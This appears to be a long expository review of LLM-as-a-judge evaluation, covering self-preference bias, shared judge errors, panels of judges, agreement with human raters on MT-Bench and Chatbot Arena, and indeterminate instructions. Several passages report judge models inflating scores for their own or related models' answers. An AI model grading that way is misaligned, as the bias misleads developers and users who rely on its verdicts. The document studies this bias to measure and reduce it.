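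No program can check HealthBench's medical criteria, so Pombal and colleagues used the majority verdict of five models instead. Relative to how they scored other models, GPT-5 gave itself 4.6 extra points out of 100 and the small Gemma 3 4B gave itself 10.9. Pombal and colleagues see a clear pattern of judges favouring themselves, but 5 of the 12 judges scored themselves lower on this measure. Self-preference was stronger for criteria in conversations about communication and emergency referrals, where a judge has more to decide than whether a fact is correct. If GPT-5 understands such a criterion differently from the five models, it will presumably use that understanding both to write its answer and to grade it, and the difference will show up as self-preference.

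Pombal and colleagues found significantly weaker self-preference with rubrics than with pairwise comparison. Asking one model to rate an answer by the number of criteria it met worked about as well as checking each criterion separately.

Having the judge reason first has had mixed results. Chen and colleagues found that reasoning made judges less likely to choose their own wrong answers, while Roytburg and colleagues found the benefit inconsistent once they added their control. In Pombal and colleagues' test on IFEval, setting Claude Sonnet 4.5 to a low level of reasoning raised its accuracy from 84% to 92%, but its self-preference ratio rose from 0.98 to 1.56. The ratios' intervals overlap, so the increase is uncertain. Accuracy and self-preference can rise together if reasoning removes most errors on other models' answers but fewer of those on the judge's own, because the remaining errors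 then favour the judge more.

### Recognition, wording and related models

The argument that judges favour their own texts because they recognise them goes back to Panickssery, Bowman and Feng's *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024). According to Chen and colleagues, it found a linear correlation between how well judges identify their own texts and how strongly they prefer them. Roytburg and colleagues reran its tests on news summaries with GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, using GPT-5 to decide which summaries were worse. The two judges chose their own worse summaries about half the time, but they chose other models' worse summaries 18 to 23 points more often. With that comparison as a control, these tests showed no sign of self-preference.

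Pombal and colleagues asked nine open judges whether they had written each answer. On LiveCodeBench, the ratio was 1.88 for answers that the judges recognised as their own and 0.72 for those they failed to recognise. On IFEval, the ratios were 1.16 and 1.09, with overlapping intervals. Recognition may therefore matter for code, although recognisable programs could also differ in other ways, such as length. There is little evidence that it matters for following instructions.

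A simpler explanation, which Pombal and colleagues attribute to Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri's *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024), is that judges may prefer familiar wording. The usual measure of familiarity is *perplexity*, which is low when a model finds a text easy to predict. If judges reward low perplexity whoever the author is, self-preference should disappear among equally predictable answers. Pombal and colleagues compared answers within the most predictable quarter and still found ratios of 1.48 on LiveCodeBench and 1.03 on HealthBench, which they count against the explanation. But the ratio on IFEval was 0.94, with an interval that includes 1, as the explanation predicts. Too few of the judges' own answers fell into the less predictable quarters for a useful comparison.

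Some judges also favoured related models, as we would expect if wording or training matters. GPT-5 was about 12 times as likely to pass tests that GPT-OSS-120B, another OpenAI model, had failed as tests that unrelated models had failed. On HealthBench, Gemma 3 4B gave the two larger Gemma models about 8 and 6 extra points. GPT-5 and Gemma 3 4B were also the two judges that favoured themselves most on HealthBench, where the Llama judges favoured neither themselves nor each other.

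Models with different family names can still be related. In *Preference Leakage* (2025), cited by Pombal and colleagues, Dawei Li and colleagues found that judges can favour models trained on data that the judges generated. A small company's model trained on GPT-4's answers could therefore have an advantage on a benchmark that GPT-4 grades, and the leaderboard wouldn't show the connection. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) suggests using one model family only for judging, but warns that the bias may persist because different developers' training texts overlap.

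### Training habits that judges may share

Overlapping training could also give unrelated models the same habits in reading instructions. *Inverse IFEval* (2025) looks for such habits in the models it evaluates, using 1,012 questions in English and Chinese that go against what models usually learn. One asks for ten pieces of advice on building a good physique without a numbered list, bullets or several paragraphs. Another gives the model ten easy questions and tells it to get exactly five right. A third asks how many televisions a factory makes in 20 days at 76 a day, and offers 1,516, 1,517, 1,518 and 1,519 as the options. The correct total is 1,520, so the model should say that none of the options is right.

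Models often followed the habit and ignored the instruction. OpenAI's o3 scored highest in English, with 75.7%. Qwen3-235B-Instruct scored 40.3% and ranked 15th on this benchmark, though it ranked 5th on IFEval. On questions with a built-in mistake, such as the one about televisions, four of the eight leading models compared scored below 30%.

The judges have to avoid the same habits as the models they grade. A judge that has learned that good advice comes in bullet points might pass a neat list even though the user ruled one out. It might also deduct marks for five mistakes that the user asked for. The first judge setup agreed with human-verified scores 88% of the time. Agreement rose to 98% after the researchers chose the most accurate judge model and prompt layout for each type of question, explained the scoring logic in more detail and added examples.

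This improvement fits the idea that judges need help to grade unusual requests, but it doesn't establish that the judges made the same mistakes as the tested models. The researchers changed the model, the layout and the explanations together and don't break down the original errors by question type. A direct test would have each judge answer the questions first. If the judges that used bullet points in their own answers also passed other models' bullet points more often, that would suggest a shared habit.

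Pombal and colleagues' results offer some evidence that judges from different families make the same mistakes. They looked at 60 cases from IFEval, apparently 12 models' answers on each of 5 criteria that every model had failed. All of these answers deserved a fail, so judges that erred at random would pass different ones. Five judges from different families tended to pass the same ones, with an agreement of 0.308 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The sample is tiny, but agreement was also above chance, at 0.154, on 1,850 similar cases from LiveCodeBench. The judges may have read the criteria the same way, or the failures may simply have been hard to see.

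### What a panel can average out

An obvious remedy for one judge's preferences is to use several judges. In *Replacing Judges with Juries*, Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) had three small models from different companies (Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5) grade answers independently. They combined the grades by vote on right-or-wrong questions and by averaging on Arena-Hard's open-ended prompts. Running all three models cost between a seventh and an eighth as much as running GPT-4 Turbo.

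On Arena-Hard's prompts, the panel's ranking of models was closer to Chatbot Arena's than any single judge's, with a rank correlation of 0.778, compared with 0.730 for GPT-3.5, 0.722 for Haiku and 0.667 for GPT-4. As a judge, GPT-4 ranked another version of GPT-4 second, while Chatbot Arena's users ranked it fourth. On one set of factual questions, every judge that Verga and colleagues tested on its own answers overrated them more than any other judge did.

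The panel's advantage over its best member was sometimes very small. On a set of questions from Google searches, the panel's chance-corrected agreement with people was 0.763, compared with 0.749 for Haiku alone. On another set, Haiku did slightly better than the panel. GPT-4 scored 0.627 on the search questions, but telling it not to overthink raised this to 0.725, so a good part of the panel's lead over GPT-4 came from GPT-4's original prompt. The factual questions came with reference answers, which left the judges little to interpret.

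Simple arithmetic shows which errors a panel can reduce. Suppose judge i gives an answer the score

s(i) = q + c + b(i) + e(i)

where q is the score that the instruction writer would give, c is an error that all the judges share, b(i) is this judge's own leaning and e(i) is random error. The average of n judges is then

panel score = q + c + (1/n) × Σ b(i) + (1/n) × Σ e(i)

If one of three judges gives its own answers 9 extra points and the other two are unbiased, the panel's average gives those answers 3 extra points. A larger panel would reduce this further, and random errors mostly cancel out. But c, the error that all the judges share, stays the same however many judges there are. If they all misread the instruction in the same way and score an answer 9 points too high, the panel's average is also 9 points too high.

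Voting has the same limit. If five judges each err independently 20% of the time, the majority is wrong only about 6% of the time. If they all err on the same 20% of answers, the majority is wrong 20% of the time.

Pombal and colleagues' panel of five model families shows both effects. On LiveCodeBench, the majority vote cut the ratio for GPT-5's answers from about 20 to 4.2. But GPT-5 had only one of the five votes, so its self-preference alone can't explain the failures that the panel still passed. At least two judges from other companies must have passed each one. On IFEval, the panel lowered most members' ratios a little, but no single reduction was statistically significant.

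Choosing judges from different companies may help less as models improve. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites a comparison of more than 350 models in which the larger and more accurate ones made highly correlated errors, even across companies. In RuVerBench, by contrast, the leading judges seldom made the same mistakes, though their errors probably still overlapped more than they would by chance.

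Pombal and colleagues also found that removing criteria on which judges disagree reduces self-preference. This filter helps find badly written criteria, but it keeps any that all the judges misread in the same way. Suppose an adult asks for an explanation "like I'm five", meaning in everyday words, and five judges take the phrase literally. All five vote for the answer that uses toy cars, so the filter keeps the case.

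## What agreement between judges and people shows

Comparing judges with one another can't reveal a misreading that they all share. Benchmark makers therefore compare judges with people, and they usually argue that a judge can replace people because it agrees with them about as often as they agree with each other. The strength of that argument depends on how the benchmark makers define agreement and which people they asked.

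### GPT-4 and the MT-Bench labelers

For MT-Bench, GPT-4 and the 58 human labelers compared answers from six models, which ranged from LLaMA-13B to GPT-4 itself. Zheng and colleagues define agreement as the probability that two randomly chosen graders give the same verdict on a randomly chosen question:

| Graders | Turn | With ties | Without ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and a labeler | First | 66% | 85% |
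| Two labelers | First | 63% | 81% |
| GPT-4 and a labeler | Second | 66% | 85% |
| Two labelers | Second | 67% | 82% |
| Random guessing | – | 33% | 50% |

"Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena" claims that GPT-4 agrees with people over 80% of the time, matching the rate at which people agree with each other. That figure counts only comparisons in which both graders chose a winner. On first turns, this was true of 859 of the 1,343 comparisons between GPT-4 and a labeler. In the other 484, at least one of them called a tie, and the vote counts imply that they agreed only about a third of the time. Two labelers agreed in just over a quarter of such cases.

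The 85% therefore describes only cases that both graders found clear enough to decide. That may be acceptable for a leaderboard, since a tie helps neither model, but the figure is less useful to someone who wants to know whether a judge can tell when two answers both did what the user asked.

Dropping ties can also make an indecisive judge look better, because Zheng and colleagues count a verdict that changes with the order of the answers as a tie. They compared three judges with about 3,000 votes from Chatbot Arena. Without ties, GPT-4 agreed with the voters 87% of the time and GPT-3.5 83%, a gap of only four points. With ties, the figures were 64% and 54%. GPT-3.5 did well on the comparisons it decided, but fewer of its comparisons remained after ties were dropped.

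GPT-4 agreed with people more than they agreed with one another, which a judge can do just by giving the most popular verdict. Zheng and colleagues explain this with an example in which three people vote A, A and B. Only one of the three pairs of people agrees, but a judge that votes A agrees with two of the three people. On first turns without ties, labelers agreed with the majority vote 90% of the time and GPT-4 did so 85% of the time. With ties, the figures were 81% and 67%. This comparison favors the labelers, whose own votes count toward the majority, but it suggests that GPT-4 was not as close to human opinion as its higher rate of agreement with individual people implies.

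The average also depends on which models the graders compared. GPT-4's agreement with people rose from 70% for closely matched models to nearly 100% for the most unequal pairs. LLaMA-13B's answers were often so poor that almost any grader would reject them. Agreement will be high on a benchmark with many such unequal pairs.

Judges from 2026 do no better on this test. Norman and colleagues report that, without ties, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 matched MT-Bench's human votes 84.9% and 84.8% of the time. They also give *Cohen's kappa*, which corrects for chance:

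kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The two judges' kappas on MT-Bench were 0.511 and 0.489. If both verdicts were equally common, 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.70, so these kappas probably include ties. On JudgeBench, whose questions have answer keys, the same judges reached 0.841 and 0.875. They are evidently much better judges of correctness than GPT-4 was in 2023. The lack of progress on MT-Bench may therefore reflect disagreement among its human graders, since a judge can't agree with two people who voted for different answers.

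### When GPT-4 changed people's minds

Zheng and colleagues give further evidence for GPT-4 as a judge. When a labeler's choice differed from GPT-4's, the voting page showed the labeler GPT-4's explanation, described as "a judgment that disagrees with your choice". The labeler could call the explanation wrong, or call it reasonable and either keep or change their vote. Labelers called it reasonable in 75% of these cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%.

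Some of the labelers who changed their minds after reading GPT-4's explanation had probably missed something it pointed out, such as a factual error. But the experiment had no comparison group of labelers who had agreed with GPT-4 and then read a well-written argument for the other side. Some of them might have changed their minds too. GPT-4 could also write a sensible explanation for either verdict, as it did when the order of two answers about Japanese etiquette changed. A labeler's willingness to accept an explanation is therefore weak evidence that the verdict was right, particularly if the question had more than one reading and the labeler hadn't written the question.

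In the remaining 41% of cases, the labelers called GPT-4's verdict reasonable but kept their own. These cases count as disagreements in the table, although the labelers didn't think GPT-4 had made a mistake.

### How bad verdicts can produce a good ranking

Most users of a leaderboard care about the order of the models, which can be right even if many verdicts are wrong. Suppose three models truly beat a baseline on 70%, 50% and 30% of instructions, and a judge flips 30% of the verdicts at random. If w is a model's true win rate and e is the share of flipped verdicts, its measured win rate is:

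measured = w × (1 − e) + (1 − w) × e

The best model keeps 70% of its wins, or 49 points, and is credited with 30% of its losses, or 9 points, for a measured win rate of 58%. The others get 50% and 42%. The judge is wrong about three instructions in ten but still ranks the models correctly. However, the gaps between models shrink from 20 points to 8, so the benchmark needs between six and seven times as many instructions to separate them with the same confidence.

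Random errors are this harmless because they affect all the models alike. Suppose the judge still gets 30% of each model's verdicts wrong, but all its errors on the best model turn wins into losses and all its errors on the middle model turn losses into wins. Their win rates become 40% and 80%. If the judge's errors on the weakest model are still random, that model stays at 42%, and the best model falls to last place even though the judge agrees with the truth as often as before.

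The same distinction applies to misread instructions. A judge that takes "like I'm five" literally may not distort a ranking if all the models are equally likely to answer with a story about toy cars. If one model tells such stories more often than the others, it gains an unfair advantage.

In a small test in *Beyond the Surface* (2025), a study of self-preference, disagreements between people and judges largely cancelled out. On 100 AlpacaEval instructions, human annotators preferred Llama 3.1 70B to its smaller 8B version 63% of the time, and the combined verdicts of three judge models preferred it 66% of the time, but people and judges agreed on only 74 of the instructions. The study takes this as evidence that the judges are reliable. That is reasonable for the win rate, but the evidence is much weaker for verdicts on single instructions, because people and judges with these preferences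 would agree about 54% of the time by chance.

### AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard against Chatbot Arena

The best-known evidence for these two benchmarks is the match between their rankings and Chatbot Arena's. Dubois and colleagues report a correlation of 0.94 for AlpacaEval and 0.98 after length control, using 38 models. They use Spearman's rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n × (n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's places in the two rankings. With 38 models, a correlation of 0.94 corresponds to a typical difference of about 3.8 places, and 0.98 to about 2.2. The increase from 0.94 to 0.98 had a p-value of 0.07, slightly above the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance.

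The 38 models cover a wide range of ability, which makes a high correlation easier to achieve. Li and colleagues compared the benchmarks on 20 models near the top of Chatbot Arena at the time. They used the ordinary Arena ranking and one based on hard prompts, with Arena's votes adjusted for style:

| Benchmark | Correlation with ordinary ranking | Correlation with style-controlled ranking | Pairs in the opposite order to the style-controlled ranking |
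|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard with style control | – | 98.6% | 6 of 190 |
| Arena-Hard | 93.2% | 94.9% | 14 of 190 |
| MT-Bench | 89.9% | 90.7% | 21 of 190 |
| AlpacaEval with length control | 91.9% | 88.1% | 28 of 190 |

The last column comes from their figures for *Kendall's tau*, another measure of rank correlation. Tau is the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. AlpacaEval's correlation of 0.98 has become 0.92 or 0.88 with different models and a different version of the human ranking. A correlation with "human preferences" therefore means little without knowing which models were compared and which version of the human ranking was used.

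The Arena-Hard paper's abstract gives the 98.6% agreement with the human ranking but leaves out that Li and colleagues applied style control to both the judge's verdicts and the human votes. The comparison is fair if the aim is to measure content apart from style, but the human ranking is then an estimate of how people would have voted if the answers had been similar in style. Agreement with the ranking from people's actual votes was 93.2%.

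A benchmark's ranking can also be uncertain even when its correlation is high. MT-Bench had a correlation of about 90%, but it could separate only 22.6% of the model pairs with confidence, so much of its ranking might change with another set of questions.

### Newer judges and close contests

Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, measured agreement on both verdicts and rankings using the same 4,000 Chatbot Arena votes. The votes covered nine models, and every voter had chosen a winner. Five judges compared the answers in both orders, and Han and Kim treated inconsistent verdicts as ties:

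| Judge | Kappa | Agreement when the judge chose a winner (approximate) | Kendall's tau | Model pairs in the opposite order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.302 | 70% | 0.889 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.266 | 69% | 0.889 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.217 | 64% | 0.667 | 6 of 36 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.202 | 63% | 0.667 | 6 of 36 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.052 | 54% | 0.167 | 15 of 36 |

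The third column is calculated from the kappas and the judges' tie rates, assuming that voters and judges chose the left and right answers about equally often. The kappas are low partly because voters never chose a tie, so every tie by a judge counts as a disagreement. But even 70% is far below the 87% GPT-4 achieved on Arena votes in 2023.

The lower agreement probably reflects closer contests rather than worse judges. The votes from 2023 included many contests between GPT-4 and weak open models, while Han and Kim took nine of the most frequently compared models from a much later collection, and these were presumably closer in ability. GPT-4 also agreed with people about 70% of the time on the closest contests it judged. Modern benchmarks mostly compare strong models, so the lower figures are probably a better guide to how well a judge's single verdicts predict people's choices today.

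Han and Kim predicted that judges would rank models much as voters did, with a median tau above 0.8, despite weak agreement on individual verdicts. The median was only 0.667. Two judges still ranked the models almost as the voters did while disagreeing with about three votes in ten, much like the judge in the flipped-verdict example. In *ProactBench* (2026), which tests whether models go usefully beyond a request, pairs of judges showed a similar gap, with kappas of 0.35 to 0.46 on single labels but rank correlations of 0.64 to 0.89.

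Han and Kim also simulated judges that made the same number of errors as the real judges, but at random. Every real judge's tau fell within the range of the simulated ones, so a ranking of nine models can't show whether a judge's errors are random. A comparison by developer suggests that the errors weren't random, since GPT-6 Luna strongly favored Anthropic's models relative to the voters, and all five judges rated models from Mistral and Alibaba lower than the voters did.

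Haiku and Flash-Lite agreed with Arena's voters more than the larger Opus and Sonnet did. Han and Kim point out that this does not necessarily make the smaller models' preferences more correct. A voter may overlook a mistake that Opus detects, in which case Opus's correct judgment lowers its agreement with the voters.

### Who the humans were

On Chatbot Arena, the person who writes the prompt also votes on the responses. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, counted about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users by January 2024. They gave users no common rubric because so many different people would struggle to apply one consistently, so each voter decides what the prompt asked for and how much each fault matters. Voters' standards have also risen over time, according to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026).

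MT-Bench's labelers were third parties who earned about $35 an hour. They could skip up to five questions if they weren't confident, and for some questions, such as mathematics, they could see a reference solution. Both options are sensible, but they probably increased agreement by reducing how often labelers had to guess.

The evidence from 2023 doesn't show that judges agree less with the people who wrote the requests than with other people, as we would expect if judges understood requests only as outsiders do. GPT-4 agreed with Arena voters, who wrote their own prompts, about as often as with MT-Bench's labelers, though the prompts and models differed. Zheng and colleagues wrote MT-Bench's questions and also cast some of the votes. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with them 92% of the time on first turns and 88% on second turns, compared with 83% and 86% for the outside labelers.

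This result is encouraging, but it comes from only about 200 votes per turn, and GPT-4's advantage disappears on second turns when the count includes ties. The researchers may also have voted on questions a colleague had written. More importantly, they wrote the judge's prompt, so they and GPT-4 may have shared a view of what makes an answer good. They also had no practical use for the answers, unlike someone who needs a travel plan or a working program.

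Chiang and colleagues compared prompt writers with third parties more directly by having experts re-grade real Arena votes. The experts agreed with the voters in 72% to 83% of cases, and with each other in 79.4% of cases in one set and 89.8% in another. Chiang and colleagues attribute the gap mostly to voters making mistakes or overlooking factual errors.

That explanation is plausible for factual questions. But two experts who read the same short prompt may agree on an interpretation that the writer never had in mind. Suppose an Arena user who wants something to read to a child asks for an explanation "like I'm five" and votes for the answer with toy cars. Two experts who prefer the plainer answer would agree with each other and disagree with the voter, who would look careless from the agreement rates alone.

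Judges show the same pattern more strongly. Han and Kim cite an analysis by the Arena team in which 12 judges compared answers to 1,460 English prompts from 2026. Even when all 12 chose the same answer, the voter agreed only 60.6% of the time. In Han and Kim's own data, the three cheaper judges all disagreed with the voter in 15.8% of the cases where each chose a winner. If their disagreements had been independent, the figure would have been 3.5%.

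Han and Kim warn that this doesn't prove the judges share an error, since every competent judge would disagree with a careless vote. They also found that Haiku, Flash-Lite and Luna were all wrong about which model people preferred in only one of the 23 pairs with a clear human preference. This suggests that much of the disagreement was noise from individual voters, but a voter with an unusual purpose would produce the same result. If one person wanted a bedtime story and every judge misunderstood the request, that vote would still have little effect on an average over a hundred votes.

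People who write requests know things that outsiders have to guess. In *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), a study of how users informally test models, annotators graded answers from the viewpoint of an assigned user. The prompts spelled out that user's requirements at length, but annotators still found it hard to decide whether an answer met them, especially for technical preferences they didn't share, such as a particular analysis of an algorithm's running time.

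*Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025) makes the comparison more precisely, though for a different task. It asked people to label the emotions in their own social media posts, then had other people and five language models label the same posts. Neither group matched the writers well, with kappas between 0 and 0.45. The models generally agreed with one another more than the human annotators did, but this consistency was not evidence that they understood the writers. An instruction usually makes the writer's meaning clearer than a post about someone's day does, because its purpose is to tell the reader what to do. The gap may therefore be smaller for instructions, but measuring it would take a similar study.

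### Doubts about the human standard

*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers adopted judges before properly testing them. It identifies four assumptions behind the practice: that judges can stand in for people, evaluate capably, work at large scale, and save money. It draws on measurement theory from the social sciences, which distinguishes *reliability*, whether a measurement gives stable results, from *validity*, whether it measures what it should.

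Most evidence for judges is evidence of *convergent validity*, meaning that a new measure correlates with an accepted one, in this case human judgment. Chehbouni and colleagues object that human judgment may itself be a poor measure. Researchers often define their criteria vaguely or not at all, and annotators then interpret them differently.

They illustrate this with SummEval, a collection of summaries that people had rated for qualities such as fluency. The original raters assessed five summaries together on a scale from 1 to 5. Later studies compared judges' scores with those ratings but had the judges use other scales or assess each summary alone. One study told the judge that a single star meant "disfluency", a term for interrupted speech. If a judge's scores still correlate with the human ones, it isn't clear what quality both sets of scores measure.

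MT-Bench avoids this fault, since its labelers and GPT-4 received almost the same instructions. But an answer can win a vote without doing what the prompt asked. Arena's "both are bad" votes come closer to measuring whether answers do so, because they let the person who wrote the prompt reject both. Zheng and colleagues merged these votes with ordinary ties when they trained a judge on Arena data, and Han and Kim excluded them. The usual agreement figures therefore make little use of the votes that could best show whether a judge recognises when both answers fail.

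The critique is a position paper whose main example concerns summaries. It weakens the evidence for judges but does not show that their verdicts are wrong. If human votes are an unreliable standard, low agreement with them is also weak evidence against a judge. High scores on ordinary answers do not rule out manipulation, because some judges can give high scores to answers unrelated to the instruction.

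People can agree much more closely if someone sets the standard first. In *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025), three trained annotators compared each of 1,994 answers with a reference answer and marked it right, partly right or wrong. The average kappa between annotators was 0.801. Of 54 models that did the same task, 27 agreed with the annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with each other, or better.

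Han and colleagues also show why correlation isn't enough when the scores themselves matter. In their example, a judge that consistently scores answers 0.3 points too low has a correlation of 0.95 with people but a kappa of only 0.45. That severity wouldn't show in a ranking, but a developer counting acceptable answers would get the wrong number.

These annotators had completed training and a trial period that required 80% accuracy. Their high agreement shows that people can learn to apply a fixed standard in the same way, but not that they would have chosen the same standard for an open-ended request, where the MT-Bench labelers often chose different ones.

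### The case for a cheap substitute

Even an imperfect judge can be useful if the alternative is to test nothing. Dubois and colleagues call Chatbot Arena only a "silver standard", because its voters may focus on surface features, and they consider it too expensive to use while developing a model. A developer may want to compare dozens of versions before releasing one. Li and colleagues estimate that running Arena-Hard costs $20 per model, for 1,000 verdicts. Zheng and colleagues paid their labelers $20 for 20 questions, so one person's verdict on each of Arena-Hard's 500 prompts would cost about $500 at that rate. Many of those prompts need a programmer or a mathematician, who would probably charge more.

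A good judge may also need fewer comparisons than people to identify the better model. Han and Kim examined 23 pairs of models with a clear human preference and asked how many verdicts it took to identify the preferred model at least 95% of the time. With Haiku or Flash-Lite, 25 verdicts were enough for 22 of the pairs. Eight pairs required 50 or more human votes, because individual votes vary so much. But GPT-6 Luna did not reach 95% on 16 pairs with up to 100 verdicts per pair. If a judge's errors consistently favor the wrong model, collecting more verdicts makes the wrong result look more certain.

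Developers without human votes may try to detect such a judge by comparing it with one from a different company. Requiring agreement with Haiku or Flash-Lite removed most of Luna's wrong conclusions but left a conclusion for only 8 of the 23 pairs. Checking Haiku and Flash-Lite against each other didn't help, because both were wrong about the same pair. Han and Kim add that a developer can't tell from agreement alone which of these situations they are in.

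Some human votes are therefore still necessary to check the judge and correct its biases. Han and Kim cite a proof by Dorner and colleagues that if a judge is no more accurate than the models it evaluates, correcting its bias can't reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half. Developers of the strongest models are the most likely to face this limit, because they may have no better model to use as a judge.

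## Instructions with more than one defensible reading

A judge and a person can disagree about an answer without either being wrong, because some instructions have more than one reasonable reading. Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) ran into this in *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, while studying ways to steer a model towards a topic, such as carrots. They gave models short, general prompts, including "Describe a place" and "Tell a story", and had a judge model, OLMo2-32B, rate from 0 to 2 how well each text followed its prompt. They then rated 1,200 of the texts themselves, using the judge's instructions and without knowing where each text came from.

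One prompt was "Explain a belief", and the answer began "A belief is a deep, personal conviction or opinion". The judge gave such answers a 2, but the researchers gave them a 1, presumably because they wanted the model to choose a belief, such as reincarnation, and explain it. In all, 176 texts got a 1 from the researchers and a 2 from the judge, and most of them followed this pattern.

English allows both readings. Someone who asks a bank clerk to "explain a mortgage" wants to know what a mortgage is, while someone who says "describe a place" wants the other person to pick one. The rest of the prompts favour the researchers' reading, but the tested models and the judge saw only one prompt at a time. The researchers also wrote the prompts, so their reading is correct if the writer's intention determines the meaning. Their ratings agreed closely on a shared set of 30 texts (mean kappa of 0.82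 across all measures), but as co-authors they all knew what the prompts were for.

This pattern accounts for much of the judge's poor result on instruction following. The judge's kappa with the researchers was 0.456 on that measure, compared with 0.620 for fluency and 0.779 for whether the text was about the intended topic. The judge and the researchers gave the same instruction-following score to 817 of 1,188 texts, or 69%. Counting the 176 disputed texts as agreements would raise the figure to 84%, about the same as for the other two measures, but that is an upper limit because not all 176 fit the pattern. Macocco and colleagues kept the judge's scores in their main results, so a definition of "belief" counts there as following the prompt fully.

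### Asking for every reasonable verdict

*Ambiguity* and *vagueness* can both leave an instruction without a single correct response. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* defines an instruction as ambiguous if it gives too little context to infer what the speaker intended, and vague if it relies on a poorly defined concept. "Explain a belief" is ambiguous, while a request for a "catchy" headline is vague because people know roughly what the word means but not how catchy the headline has to be.

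Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, study how instructions with more than one defensible reading affect tests of judges. They call it *rating indeterminacy* when a single rater could consider more than one rating correct. In ordinary disagreement, by contrast, each rater is sure of one rating, but raters choose different ones. Most tests use *forced choice*, which makes every rater pick one option, so their results don't distinguish the two. Guerdan and colleagues propose asking for a *response set* instead, meaning every rating that could reasonably apply.

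Suppose two groups of 100 people judge whether the plain explanation of inflation follows the instruction "like I'm five". In the first group, 60 are sure it does and 40 are sure it doesn't. In the second, 20 are sure it does and 80 think either verdict is reasonable, depending on what the writer meant. If everyone must choose one verdict and half of those 80 choose "yes", both groups give 60 votes for "yes" and 40 for "no". If people can instead give a response set, selecting every verdict they find reasonable, "yes" is acceptable to 60% of the first group and 100% of the second, and "no" is acceptable to 40% of the first and 80% of the second.

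Collecting more votes doesn't help, because the split stays at 60 to 40. Guerdan and colleagues prove that, under their model of how people rate, forced choices reveal the response sets only if the task is *fully specified*, meaning that it has a separate option for every combination of ratings a person might consider reasonable. For example, raters might have to choose "maybe" whenever both "yes" and "no" would be reasonable. In a pairwise comparison, a clearly defined tie could serve as that option. MT-Bench allows ties but doesn't reserve them for cases where the better answer depends on how the instruction is read, so a tie there can also mean that the two answers are equally good.

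Agreement between a judge and people can then mean several things, depending on what raters provide and how the researchers combine it:

| Raters give | Combined human rating | Typical measure |
|---|---|---|
| One rating | The most popular rating | Hit rate, Cohen's kappa |
| One rating | The share of raters who chose each option | KL divergence |
| All reasonable ratings | Every option that enough raters included | Coverage |
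| All reasonable ratings | The share of raters who included each option | Mean squared error |

The hit rate is how often the judge's most frequent rating matches the people's. The measures based on shares compare the numbers directly. If h(k) is the human share for option k and j(k) is the judge's, then for one item:

KL divergence = Σ h(k) × log(h(k) / j(k))

squared error = Σ (h(k) − j(k))²

Both measures are zero for a perfect match. If one of the two groups above were people and the other a judge, the KL divergence between their forced choices would be zero, but the squared error between their response sets would be (1.0 − 0.6)² + (0.8 − 0.4)², or 0.32.

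### How forced choice can pick the wrong judge

An invented example shows how the choice between these measures can change which judge looks better. A benchmark maker tests two judges on 100 answers. People agree that 50 follow the instructions and 20 don't. The other 30 follow them on one reading but not on another. People consider either verdict reasonable for these 30, but choose "no" if they have to pick one.

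| Kind of answer | Number | People | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear pass | 50 | Yes | Yes for 45, no for 5 | Yes |
| Clear failure | 20 | No | No | No |
| Depends on the reading | 30 | Either, but no if forced | No only | Either, but yes if forced |

With forced choice, judge A agrees with people on 95 of 100 answers and judge B on 70, so the benchmark maker chooses A. With response sets, A matches people on 65 answers and B on all 100. Judge A never detects the second reading, and it scores higher under forced choice only because it happens to pick the same side as people do when they must pick one.

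If an answer should pass when it fits any reasonable reading, 80 answers should pass. Judge A passes only 45, and judge B passes all 80. If an answer must fit every reasonable reading, 50 should pass, and judge B's response sets identify exactly those 50. But if the benchmark maker collects only a single verdict per answer, judge B passes 80 again, and judge A's total of 45 is closer to the correct number. A judge that detects both readings is therefore most useful if its output format lets it report both.

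### Eleven tasks and nine judges

Guerdan and colleagues tested this on 11 rating tasks from existing datasets, with up to 200 items each. The tasks covered toxic comments, whether one sentence follows from another, the quality and accuracy of summaries, and replies in conversations. Where the number of human raters is known, between 3 and 100 people had rated each item. Each judge rated every item ten times with a forced-choice prompt and ten times with a prompt asking for all reasonable options.

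They then asked how much worse a judge would do in practice if a developer chose it by each measure of agreement. They considered content filtering, where the judge should block the same outputs as people would, and prevalence estimation, where it should find the same share of outputs with a property, such as toxicity. Both uses require a threshold, for example blocking a comment if at least 30% of raters would accept "toxic" as a rating. Guerdan and colleagues want the person using the judge to set it, since a site for children and a site for historians may need different thresholds.

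In an early version of the study, with eight judges, Mistral Small ranked first on the toxicity task by response sets but seventh by forced choice. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first by forced choice, but its filtering decisions were 30% less consistent with people's than Mistral Small's were. Guerdan and colleagues used nine judges in the published version, and they report a largest loss of 31% in its abstract. The gap in rank is smaller in the example that accompanies Guerdan's code, where the best judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, ranks fourth by forced choice.

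These are the worst cases. On one of the sentence tasks, the same judge ranked first on both the usual measure and the practical test. For the toxicity task, the researchers deliberately chose comments that people disagreed about, so a random sample would probably show a smaller loss.

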